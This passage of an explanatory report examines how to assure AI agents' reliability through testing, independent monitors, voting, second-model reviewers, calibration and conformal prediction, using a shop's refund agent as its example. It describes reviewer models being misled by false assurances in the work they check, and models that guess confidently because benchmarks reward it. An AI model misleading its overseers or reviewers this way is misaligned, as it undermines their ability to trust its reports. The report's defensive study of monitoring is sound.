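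Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate a customer can claim. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the shop handles about 60,000 requests with each version. Even if it checked them all and found no mistakes, it could claim at best a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, and by then the version would be out of date. A manager who checks a hundred cases a week would check about 430 a month, enough to claim at best a rate of 1 in 140. The shop can gain time by staying on one version for as long as the supplier offers it, but a new returns policy or a different search tool also changes the system.

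The shop can carry over some evidence by keeping its old test requests and a clerk's verdicts on them, then running the requests on the new version. The clerk needs to review only the decisions that changed. This works well for agent A, whose decisions never change by chance. Agent B decides differently on 32% of pairs of identical requests, so the clerk would have to review about 960 of 3,000 decisions even if the supplier had changed nothing. If developers use the old requests to adjust the agent, however, passing them no longer shows how the agent would handle new requests.

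An assessor could also argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and Zhao cite several studies that quantify this argument when there is evidence that the new system is an improvement. That evidence is hard to get for language models, since a version with a better average score can still be worse at a specific task, such as handling gift cards.

Salako and Muhammad describe a rule for counting tests after a failure has been repaired. The assessor counts the failure and assumes that the repair made no difference, which is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. For the assessor who needed 4,602 tests without a failure, one failure raises the total required to 9,229, including the tests already done. The rule protects against repairs that don't work or that introduce new faults.

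### From refunds to catastrophes

Testing can show whether an agent that pays refunds is reliable enough, because a failure rate of a few in 1,000 may be acceptable and a clerk can check 3,000 requests in less than three working weeks. Mistakes made in service also provide data, at a cost the shop can bear. If the shop checked 10,000 requests and found 30 mistakes, the failure rate would probably be between 2.2 and 4.1 in 1,000. The shop's main worries would be undetected mistakes, fraud and updates, rather than the number of tests.

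Testing before service can't show that a flight-control system is as reliable as society wants, whether or not the system is deterministic. Engineers can't wait to learn from its failures either, so they rely on evidence that the program has no faults. Rushby notes that a program's failure probability can't be greater than the probability that it is imperfect. If engineers are justifiably 99.9% sure that a small program is perfect, they can claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 without any statistical testing. For a language model, which is almost certainly imperfect, the same argument gives an upper limit close to 1.

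Suppose a shop's office agent has permission to delete the order database but never did so in 3,000 tests. Those tests put an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 1,000 requests, which at 2,000 requests a day would still allow two deletions a day. Lowering that limit to one deletion in ten years would take about 22 million tests without a deletion. Removing the permission takes a minute. If an agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job, a simpler, separate program can check each use of it.

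## Independent monitors, redundancy and second reviewers

Engineers have long had to use components they can't fully verify. One answer is to put a much simpler program, called a monitor, between the component and the outside world. The monitor blocks unsafe outputs or hands control to a simpler fallback that engineers can verify. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture of the 1990s.

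### How runtime assurance works

Suppose the plant replaces the controller on its oil cooler with a neural network that wastes less water. Nobody can prove that the network will always keep the oil below 130°F, so the engineers add a monitor in five steps.

1. They state the hazard as a property of the plant: the oil must never exceed 130°F.
2. They choose a fallback that they can verify, in this case the old proportional controller.
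3. They calculate how early the monitor has to act. If the oil never warms faster than 0.1°F per second and the fallback needs up to 15 seconds to stop a rise, the oil can warm by another 1.5°F after the switch. The monitor therefore has to act at 128.5°F.
4. They connect the monitor, which reads the temperature many times a second. Below 128.5°F, the network's commands reach the valve. At 128.5°F, the monitor disconnects the network and connects the fallback.
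5. They decide when the network may take over again, for example after an hour of normal temperatures. Otherwise control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

The engineers now have to verify the monitor, the fallback, the switch and the assumed rate of warming, but not the network. Their argument would hold even if the network's commands were random. The system loses some efficiency because the fallback will sometimes take over when the network's commands would have been safe.

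### A monitor for refunds

The shop can do much the same by removing the agent's permission to pay refunds. The agent then only proposes them, and a short, separate program pays them under three rules.

- Amount: a refund plus any earlier refunds on the same order can't exceed the price that the customer paid, and no single refund can exceed $200.
- Identity: the customer has to log in to the account that placed the order, and the money can go only to the card that paid for it.
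- Reversibility: the program holds each payment for 48 hours, during which a clerk can cancel it.

If a proposal breaks the first or second rule, the program passes the case to a member of staff. This fallback is easy to provide because the customer can safely wait a day. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a monitor that shuts down one of its systems needs another system to take over.

The payment program has to get the price and the customer's identity from the shop's own records. If it took the price from the agent's message, a wrong price would pass the check. The alarm on the Royal Majesty had this weakness because it compared two positions calculated from the same compass and speed readings.

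### Possible perfection and the two-channel result

Two protection systems that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 will both fail on 1 in a million only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because some demands may be hard for both systems. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each still fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but both fail on 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

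Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. The problem arose at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. They call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning it may never fail however long it operates.

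Their argument replaces the chance that the simple system fails on a particular demand with the chance that it is imperfect:

1. The reactor is unprotected only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. The simple system can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that if it is imperfect, it fails every time the complex system does.
4. Whether it is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, which doesn't depend on how hard today's demand is.

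It follows that

probability that both fail ≤ (probability that the complex system fails) × (probability that the simple system is imperfect)

If the complex system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They suggest a cautious value of 1 in 100,000 for this term, which raises the total to about 1 in 50,000. Reducing the first two figures to 1 in 10,000 each would lower their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because the term for common causes would stay the same.

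A similar formula applies to a monitor. Suppose the agent proposes a refund above the purchase price in 1 request in 1,000, and the shop is 99% sure that its payment program enforces the limit perfectly. Ignoring common causes, the shop can expect at most 1 overpayment in 100,000 requests, or one every 50 days. This figure is an average of two cases. There is a 99% chance that the program is perfect and no overpayment will ever occur, and a 1% chance that it is faulty and could let through as many as two a day, in which case the first overpayment would reveal the fault.

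### What the monitor has to cover

The two-channel result is useful only if the monitor is simple enough that engineers can believe it is perfect. Formal proofs and tests can support that belief, but a single failure in the final tests rules it out. If the monitor were a language model, its probability of imperfection would be practically 1, so multiplying by it would give almost no improvement.

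The monitor's specification also has to cover the hazard. The agent mishandles 3 requests in 1,000. If one is an overpayment and two are wrong statements about the returns policy, a payment limit that catches every overpayment still leaves 2 errors in 1,000. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, attributes all software-related aircraft incidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the safety argument for the whole system, instead of the detailed requirements for each component.

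Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on 8 February 2005, near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

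A monitor can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays. The monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a fault in the aircraft's data network, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Although the monitor worked as specified, a high roll rate was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect.

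The acceptable rate of false alarms therefore depends on how much harm each one does. If the payment program wrongly blocks a refund, the customer waits and a clerk loses a few minutes, so the shop can use strict rules. An automatic reset in flight needs much stronger evidence that something is wrong.

### Redundancy by voting

Some tasks are too complicated for a simple monitor. An older idea, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. The very high reliability claimed for it depends on the versions failing independently.

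Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

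Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

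In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times in the next million tests, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the model or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

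The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is very large, even though a much smaller one would contain them.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. Voting can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share, because those two outvote the third.

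Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus aircraft had flown for years with deliberately different flight-control programs, apparently without a critical failure in the systems that used this method. Rushby explains that it is still hard to claim a precise benefit in advance, because the assessor would have to measure how often the versions fail together, and joint failures rare enough to make the method useful are too rare to measure.

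### Errors that language models share

If a shop decides each refund by a majority vote of several companies' models, the majority may still be wrong, because the models are trained on much of the same text and, as Kim and colleagues found, tend to make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer. On some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would give about 33%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

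Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such correlation does to a vote. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. These figures are probably worse than they would be on a clear factual task, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many items.

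The correlation between pairs of models doesn't fully determine how accurate their combined vote is. In this invented example, each model is wrong on two of four questions, and any two models are both wrong on one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: models that are wrong | P, Q, R | P | Q | R | 3 of 4 |
| Second group: models that are wrong | P, Q | P, R | Q, R | None | 1 of 4 |

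The two groups have the same error rates and the same correlations, but the first does much better in a vote. Even so, every member of the first group fails on question 1, so no way of choosing among their answers could get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 real models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. Since strong models solve nearly all of these problems, some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or the grading.

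### Voting over repeated runs

Running one model several times is cheaper than using several models. The shop can have the agent propose a decision five times and act only on the majority decision. If the decision is yes-or-no and the runs are independent, the chance that the majority is right depends on how often the agent is right about that particular request.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
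|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting removes random variation and leaves the agent's usual answer. Agent B, which is right 80% of the time on every request, becomes much more accurate. Agent A gains nothing because it always makes the same mistake on gift cards and partly returned sets. If an agent usually gets a request wrong, voting makes the right answer even less likely.

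Majority voting can also make those errors harder to notice. If an agent is right on 40% of runs, a clerk who saw five proposals would usually see them disagree and know that the case is doubtful. A system that reports only the majority decision hides that disagreement. The shop should therefore record the votes and send split decisions to a person, though this won't catch errors that every run shares.

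Votes are also easy to count only when the outputs are comparable. Five refund decisions can be sorted into approvals and refusals, but five repairs to the same program may all differ, and combining parts of them could produce code that none of the runs tested.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check the first one's work for mistakes, as an alternative to voting. Developers already use models to judge outputs in tests, and a reviewer does the same before an output takes effect. The reviewer's usefulness depends on how readily it accepts what it is told.

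In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. Each model received a function and notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao sometimes replaced true notes with false ones. A false assurance was a note that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. The models could have detected either kind of error by reading the function.

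One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms instead raised its accuracy on functions that programmers had already repaired, from 67% to 79%, because the alarms prompted it to look for the check and it found one. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

The researchers then tested seven new models. False assurances significantly lowered the flaw detection rates of four of these models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's eleven model configurations. One exception to the overall pattern was a model that called nearly every function unsafe, so neither kind of note affected its answers much.

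The models failed mainly because they didn't check the assurances, rather than because they couldn't. When asked to verify each claim separately, deepseek-chat rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. People who follow an automated aid without looking at their gauges make a similar mistake.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could have been chance. Checking each claim in a separate step and showing the reviewer which claims the code contradicted worked better. In a test on new functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain with a second model was half as large and could also have been chance.

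The experiment used invented notes and single functions, so it doesn't show how often reviewers are misled in practice. But it suggests that the shop should give the reviewing model the delivery date and the returns policy, and have it work out the deadline before it sees the agent's conclusion. Otherwise, if the agent writes "I confirmed that this return is within the deadline", the reviewer may accept the statement without checking it.

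Giving a second model separate evidence probably matters more than choosing one from a different company. A second model that reads the same outdated policy will tend to repeat the first one's error, just as the Royal Majesty's officers repeated the GPS error when they plotted its positions on a paper chart. A different kind of check is better still where one exists, such as a program that subtracts the delivery date from today's date, because persuasive wording can't affect the result.

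The shop also has to measure how independent the reviewer is, which requires testing it on the agent's own errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts only the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, because what matters is whether the second exposes the first one's errors. Suppose an agent mishandles 3 requests in 1,000, and its reviewer misses 20% of mistakes in a general test but 70% of this agent's mistakes. From the general test, the shop would expect 0.6 errors per 1,000 requests to get through, but the real figure would be 2.1.

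### When no rule describes the harm

A critic could object that monitors deal with the easy part of the problem. A program can compare two prices, but no short rule can recognise a misleading summary or bad advice. If the worst harms come from what an output means, even a perfect check of its form may give the shop false confidence.

This is true of monitors that judge outputs, but a shop can also limit what an output can do. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and found that containment was one of four ways organisations establish trust in systems that use generative AI. With containment, engineers treat the model as untrusted and build safety into the software around it, for example by removing the office agent's permission to delete the order database.

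Suppose the refunds that the agent handles alone normally total $20,000 a day, and the payment program stops paying them at $25,000 a day. If the shop reviews refunds once a week, a fault could pay out at most $175,000 between reviews. The shop could still cancel the last two days' payments, limiting the loss to $125,000. If it reviewed refunds every day, it could cancel every wrong payment that the review revealed. A transaction is reversible in practice only if someone notices the error in time, so silent defects weaken this protection too.

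The limits also have to leave room for ordinary business. A cap of $25,000 won't stop an agent that wrongly pays out an extra $500 a day, and a much tighter cap would send so many cases to staff that they might approve them without reading. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that an agent's errors can accumulate from step to step and that some actions are irreversible. They found that developers in all four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems and robotics, had made only limited use of formal verification together with runtime monitoring.

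Containment works worst when the harm comes from what the agent says. The shop can't recall a customer's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger, though it can deny the agent access to addresses it doesn't need. A customer wrongly told that the deadline has passed may throw the coat away. The shop can prevent that error by having ordinary software insert the deadline from the current policy. But rude replies, poor advice and unfair treatment of some customers can stay within every limit, so the shop still has to find them among thousands of acceptable replies.

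## How far a system's stated confidence can be used

A clerk who has to find a few bad replies among thousands would save a lot of time if the agent marked the ones it had probably got wrong. Developers can get a confidence score from a language model by asking it for a percentage, reading the probabilities of the tokens it produced, or running the request several times and counting how often the results agree. With any of these methods, the shop needs to know how well the score predicts the agent's errors.

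### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it states 80% confidence on many replies, about 80% of those replies should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give correct outputs higher confidence than wrong ones, and a system can have it without being calibrated, or be calibrated without it.

Suppose three agents each handle 1,000 requests and get 900 right. Agent C states 90% confidence in every reply. Agent D states 98% on 800 replies, of which 784 are right, and 58% on the other 200, of which 116 are right. Agent E makes the same errors as D but states 99% on the 800 and 95% on the 200.

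Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help a clerk choose which replies to check. A clerk with time to check 200 replies can only pick them at random, and will find about 20 of the 100 errors. With D or E, the clerk checks the 200 replies with the lowest scores and finds 84.

Researchers usually report three measures. For expected calibration error, they sort outputs into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between the average confidence and the share that were right in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

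expected calibration error = sum of (group's share of outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

For agent E this is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.37, or 0.082.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

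The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. An agent gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true probability.

| | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | About 20 |
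| Agent D | 0 | 0.86 | 0.064 | 84 |
| Agent E | 0.082 | 0.86 | 0.092 | 84 |

C has a slightly better Brier score than E, but E's confidence is far more useful to the clerk. E's fault, poor calibration, is also easier to repair. Once a clerk has marked enough of E's replies as right or wrong, the shop can read "95%" as "58%". Relabelling can't help with C, because all its replies have the same stated confidence.

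Randomness in an agent's results limits how well a confidence score can predict success before an attempt. Agent B, from the earlier examples, has an 80% chance of success on every request, so the best forecast before any attempt is 80%, which puts B in the same position as C. A score that the agent produces after the attempt can be more accurate, because any error is already in the output.

### How well agents rate their own work

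In their study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task on two benchmarks, τ-bench for customer service and GAIA for general assistants. Many of the earlier models were poorly calibrated. Recent ones were noticeably better, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. On GAIA, calibration and discrimination also declined modestly as tasks became harder, though models differed a lot.

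The researchers suggest that developers have deliberately trained for calibration. Rising success rates could also explain part of the improvement. If an agent always states 95% confidence and its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, its calibration error falls from 0.35 to 0.05, but its stated confidence still can't be used to tell which tasks it failed. That would fit the GAIA results, where calibration improved but discrimination didn't.

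Mistakes in a benchmark can distort these measures too. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks with the 26 that have no known errors, agents looked much better calibrated on the 26. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But a capable agent fails few of the 26 tasks, so the estimates of discrimination on τ-bench are imprecise. The shop's work resembles τ-bench more than GAIA, which is mildly encouraging, but the shop would have to measure discrimination on its own requests.

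### Guessing and abstaining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model has no search tool or documents. The firm instructs it to answer only if it is confident, and tells it that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, each asked once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

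The test's best-known result is its "hallucination rate". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, but the rate has a narrower meaning than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers were wrong. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

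The table combines figures from that leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The table's approximate values are derived from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | About 57% | About 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 4–5% | 54 |
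| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | About 65% | 50% | About 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | About 2% | 46 |

Opus 5.5 therefore answered about one question in six incorrectly. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate but gave fewer wrong answers, because it got more questions right. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra's rate had been 50% in October.

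Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right answer counts for it, and Fable 5.2 scores highest. Gemini 4 Carbon would rank above Fable 5.2 if a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a right one did good.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. One that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero. In the 2025 test, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, that would have put it fourth out of 36 models. The instructions also don't define "confident" as a percentage, so two models that estimate their own accuracy equally well could score differently because one applies a stricter standard. The results are also of little use for judging an agent that can look things up, such as the shop's agent, which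 should be reading the returns policy rather than recalling it.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing.

A model first learns to imitate a vast amount of text. Some facts follow patterns that it can learn. Others, such as one shop's returns deadline, are arbitrary, and a model that has hardly encountered them can't tell the true version from false ones that sound just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues treat this as an ordinary classification error, which leads the model to produce some false statements.

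The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 600 if it abstains when unsure and an average of 680 if it always guesses, so developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess.

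Subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer changes this. If the penalty is p points and the model's chance of being right is c, answering gains c − (1 − c)p on average, which is positive only if

c > p ÷ (1 + p)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if a wrong answer loses 9 points, when it is more than 90% likely. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, and think that extra hallucination tests won't be enough.

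One objection is that the incentive also comes from training models on people's preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not remove that incentive, and overseers could still see answers worded more confidently than the model's internal probabilities justify.

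*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is unavoidable, in the sense that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof doesn't establish how often models have to make false statements in practice. A program that answered only from a list of checked facts and declined everything else would make no false statements, though it would be of little use to most customers. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so some of the information needed to decide when to abstain is already available.

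Recent test results suggest that developers have a good deal of control over guessing. On the earlier version of its test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, but doesn't show that a change in grading caused the fall. Artificial Analysis has also added the hallucination rate to its general index of model ability, where it counts for 5% and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. In the example above, always guessing would raise the accuracy part from 6 points to 6.8 and cut the hallucination part from 5 points to zero. Most of the other tests in the index still give no credit for declining a task.

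However, no single penalty suits every use. The shop would want its agent to decline a doubtful refund, but might want a guess when a programmer asks where a bug could be.

### Selective answering

In selective answering, an output takes effect only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and a person handles the rest. The shop could set this up in four steps.

1. A clerk marks a sample of past replies as right or wrong.
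2. The shop sorts them by confidence. For each possible threshold, it works out the share of replies that would go out and the error rate among them.
3. It picks the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate.
4. It tests that threshold on a new sample, because the best-looking threshold in the first sample probably owes something to luck.

With agent D and a threshold of 90%, 80% of replies go out and 2% of those are wrong, compared with 10% without a threshold. The clerk gets the other 200 replies and has to correct 84 of them. With agent C, every threshold releases either all replies or none. Agent E can do as well as D, but only if the shop uses the marked replies to choose a threshold between 95% and 99%. If the shop trusted E's stated figures and chose 90%, every reply would go out.

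Selective answering becomes harder to run as errors become rarer. The shop's real agent mishandles about six of 2,000 requests a day. Suppose the 5% of replies with the lowest confidence scores contain 70% of the errors. The clerk then reviews 100 replies a day, of which about four are wrong. That is far better than reading all 2,000, but the older research on monitoring suggests that the clerk's attention will suffer when so few of the flagged replies contain errors.

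### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, uses a system's confidence scores to produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or the system to be deterministic.

Suppose the agent can refund, offer credit or refuse, and gives each option a probability. The shop wants sets of options that contain the right decision at least 80% of the time.

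1. The shop collects a calibration set of past requests that nobody used to build or adjust the agent. A clerk decides each one. This example uses nine requests, though a real calibration set should have hundreds.
2. For each request, the shop calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the clerk's decision. If the agent gave the right option 95%, the score is 0.05.
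3. It sorts the scores, here 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.90.
4. It multiplies the chosen probability by the number of requests plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.72.
5. For a new request, the set includes every option with an error score of at most 0.72, which means a probability of at least 28%.

If the agent assigns a new request an 85% probability of a refund, 10% of credit and 5% of refusal, the set contains only the refund. If the probabilities are 48% for a refund, 15% for credit and 37% for refusal, the set contains both refund and refusal, and the case can go to a clerk.

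The guarantee depends on one assumption, which is that the calibration requests and the new one are exchangeable. This means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Requests drawn at random from the same stream are exchangeable. When requests are exchangeable, the new request's error score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set includes the right decision.

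This 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new requests. A shop's actual share typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points with only nine calibration requests, and by about one point with 999.

The guarantee covers all requests together, so the error rate can be higher among requests whose set contains a single option. Suppose that 70 of 100 sets contain one option and that the method misses the right decision 20 times. If all 20 misses are in single-option sets, a shop that acted on those sets automatically would be wrong in 29% of them. To limit errors among automatic decisions, the shop can settle on a rule for making them and then have a clerk check a fresh sample. If the clerk checks 1,500 decisions and finds no mistakes, the 3/n rule would support a claim of at most 2 errors in 1,000.

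The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of request separately. If gift cards make up 10% of requests and the method misses the right decision on every one, it can still meet a 90% target overall. If gift cards then rise to 30% of requests after Christmas, the requests are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, and the share of the method's sets that contain the right decision falls to 70%. A new model version, a changed returns policy or a fraudster also breaks exchangeability. The shop can calibrate separately for gift cards, but only if it has identified them as a separate category and has enough marked cases.

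### Guarantees for free text

A free-text reply has no short list of options to choose from. In 2023, Victor Quach and colleagues proposed that a system keep generating replies until a calibrated stopping rule is met, so that the set contains at least one acceptable reply with a chosen probability. This suits a programmer who can compare three bug fixes, but not a customer who wants a single reply.

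Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto suggested another method in 2024. Software splits a reply into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. It sets the threshold using replies whose claims people have marked as true or false. With a target of 90%, at least 90% of the edited replies should contain no false claim. This again holds on average and for exchangeable requests.

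This guarantee is weaker than a customer might suppose. A system can meet the target by saying very little, since a reply with every claim deleted contains no false claim. Deletion can also make a true reply misleading. "You can return the coat within 60 days" and "The label must still be attached" are both true, but a customer who receives only the first may cut off the label. The guarantee also depends on the judgments of the people who marked the calibration replies. If they accepted a 30-day deadline because they were reading an old policy, the method will keep that error and count it as correct.

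### A thermometer's tolerance and a model's "95% sure"

Engineers have always worked with instruments that are slightly inaccurate. The sensor in the oil cooler might have a stated tolerance of ±1°F, which its maker established by comparing the sensor with a more accurate reference. The tolerance holds over a stated range of temperatures and until the next scheduled recalibration. Engineers can use it directly in calculations. If the monitor has to act before the oil passes 128.5°F, they set it to act at a reading of 127.5°F.

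| | Sensor with a tolerance of ±1°F | Model that states "95% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure describes | How far off a reading can be | How often such answers are wrong, if the model is calibrated |
| Where it comes from | Comparison with a reference | The model's own output |
| When it holds | Within a stated range, until a stated date | For requests like those on which someone has checked it |
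| How to use it | Add a safety margin | Decide which outputs to check first |

The difference in the first row matters most in practice. A reading of 120°F from a working sensor means that the oil is between 119°F and 121°F. A confidence of 95% means that one answer in twenty is wrong, and it puts no limit on how wrong that answer can be. An operator can allow for the sensor's error with a safety margin, but no margin can correct a refund that was mistakenly refused.

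The shop can reduce the difference in the second row. It can compare the agent's stated confidence with a clerk's verdicts to find out how often answers marked "95%" are correct for its own requests, much as a laboratory certifies a sensor. The sensor's stated accuracy can also be wrong, since a stuck sensor still has "±1°F" printed on its case. The shop would need scheduled tests, as the plant does, and a new comparison whenever the supplier changes the model.

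## Trust and reliance: matching them to what the system can do

A well-tested confidence score helps only if it changes what somebody does. A clerk who sees "95% sure" still has to decide whether to read the agent's reply before sending it, and that decision depends partly on how much the clerk trusts the agent.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

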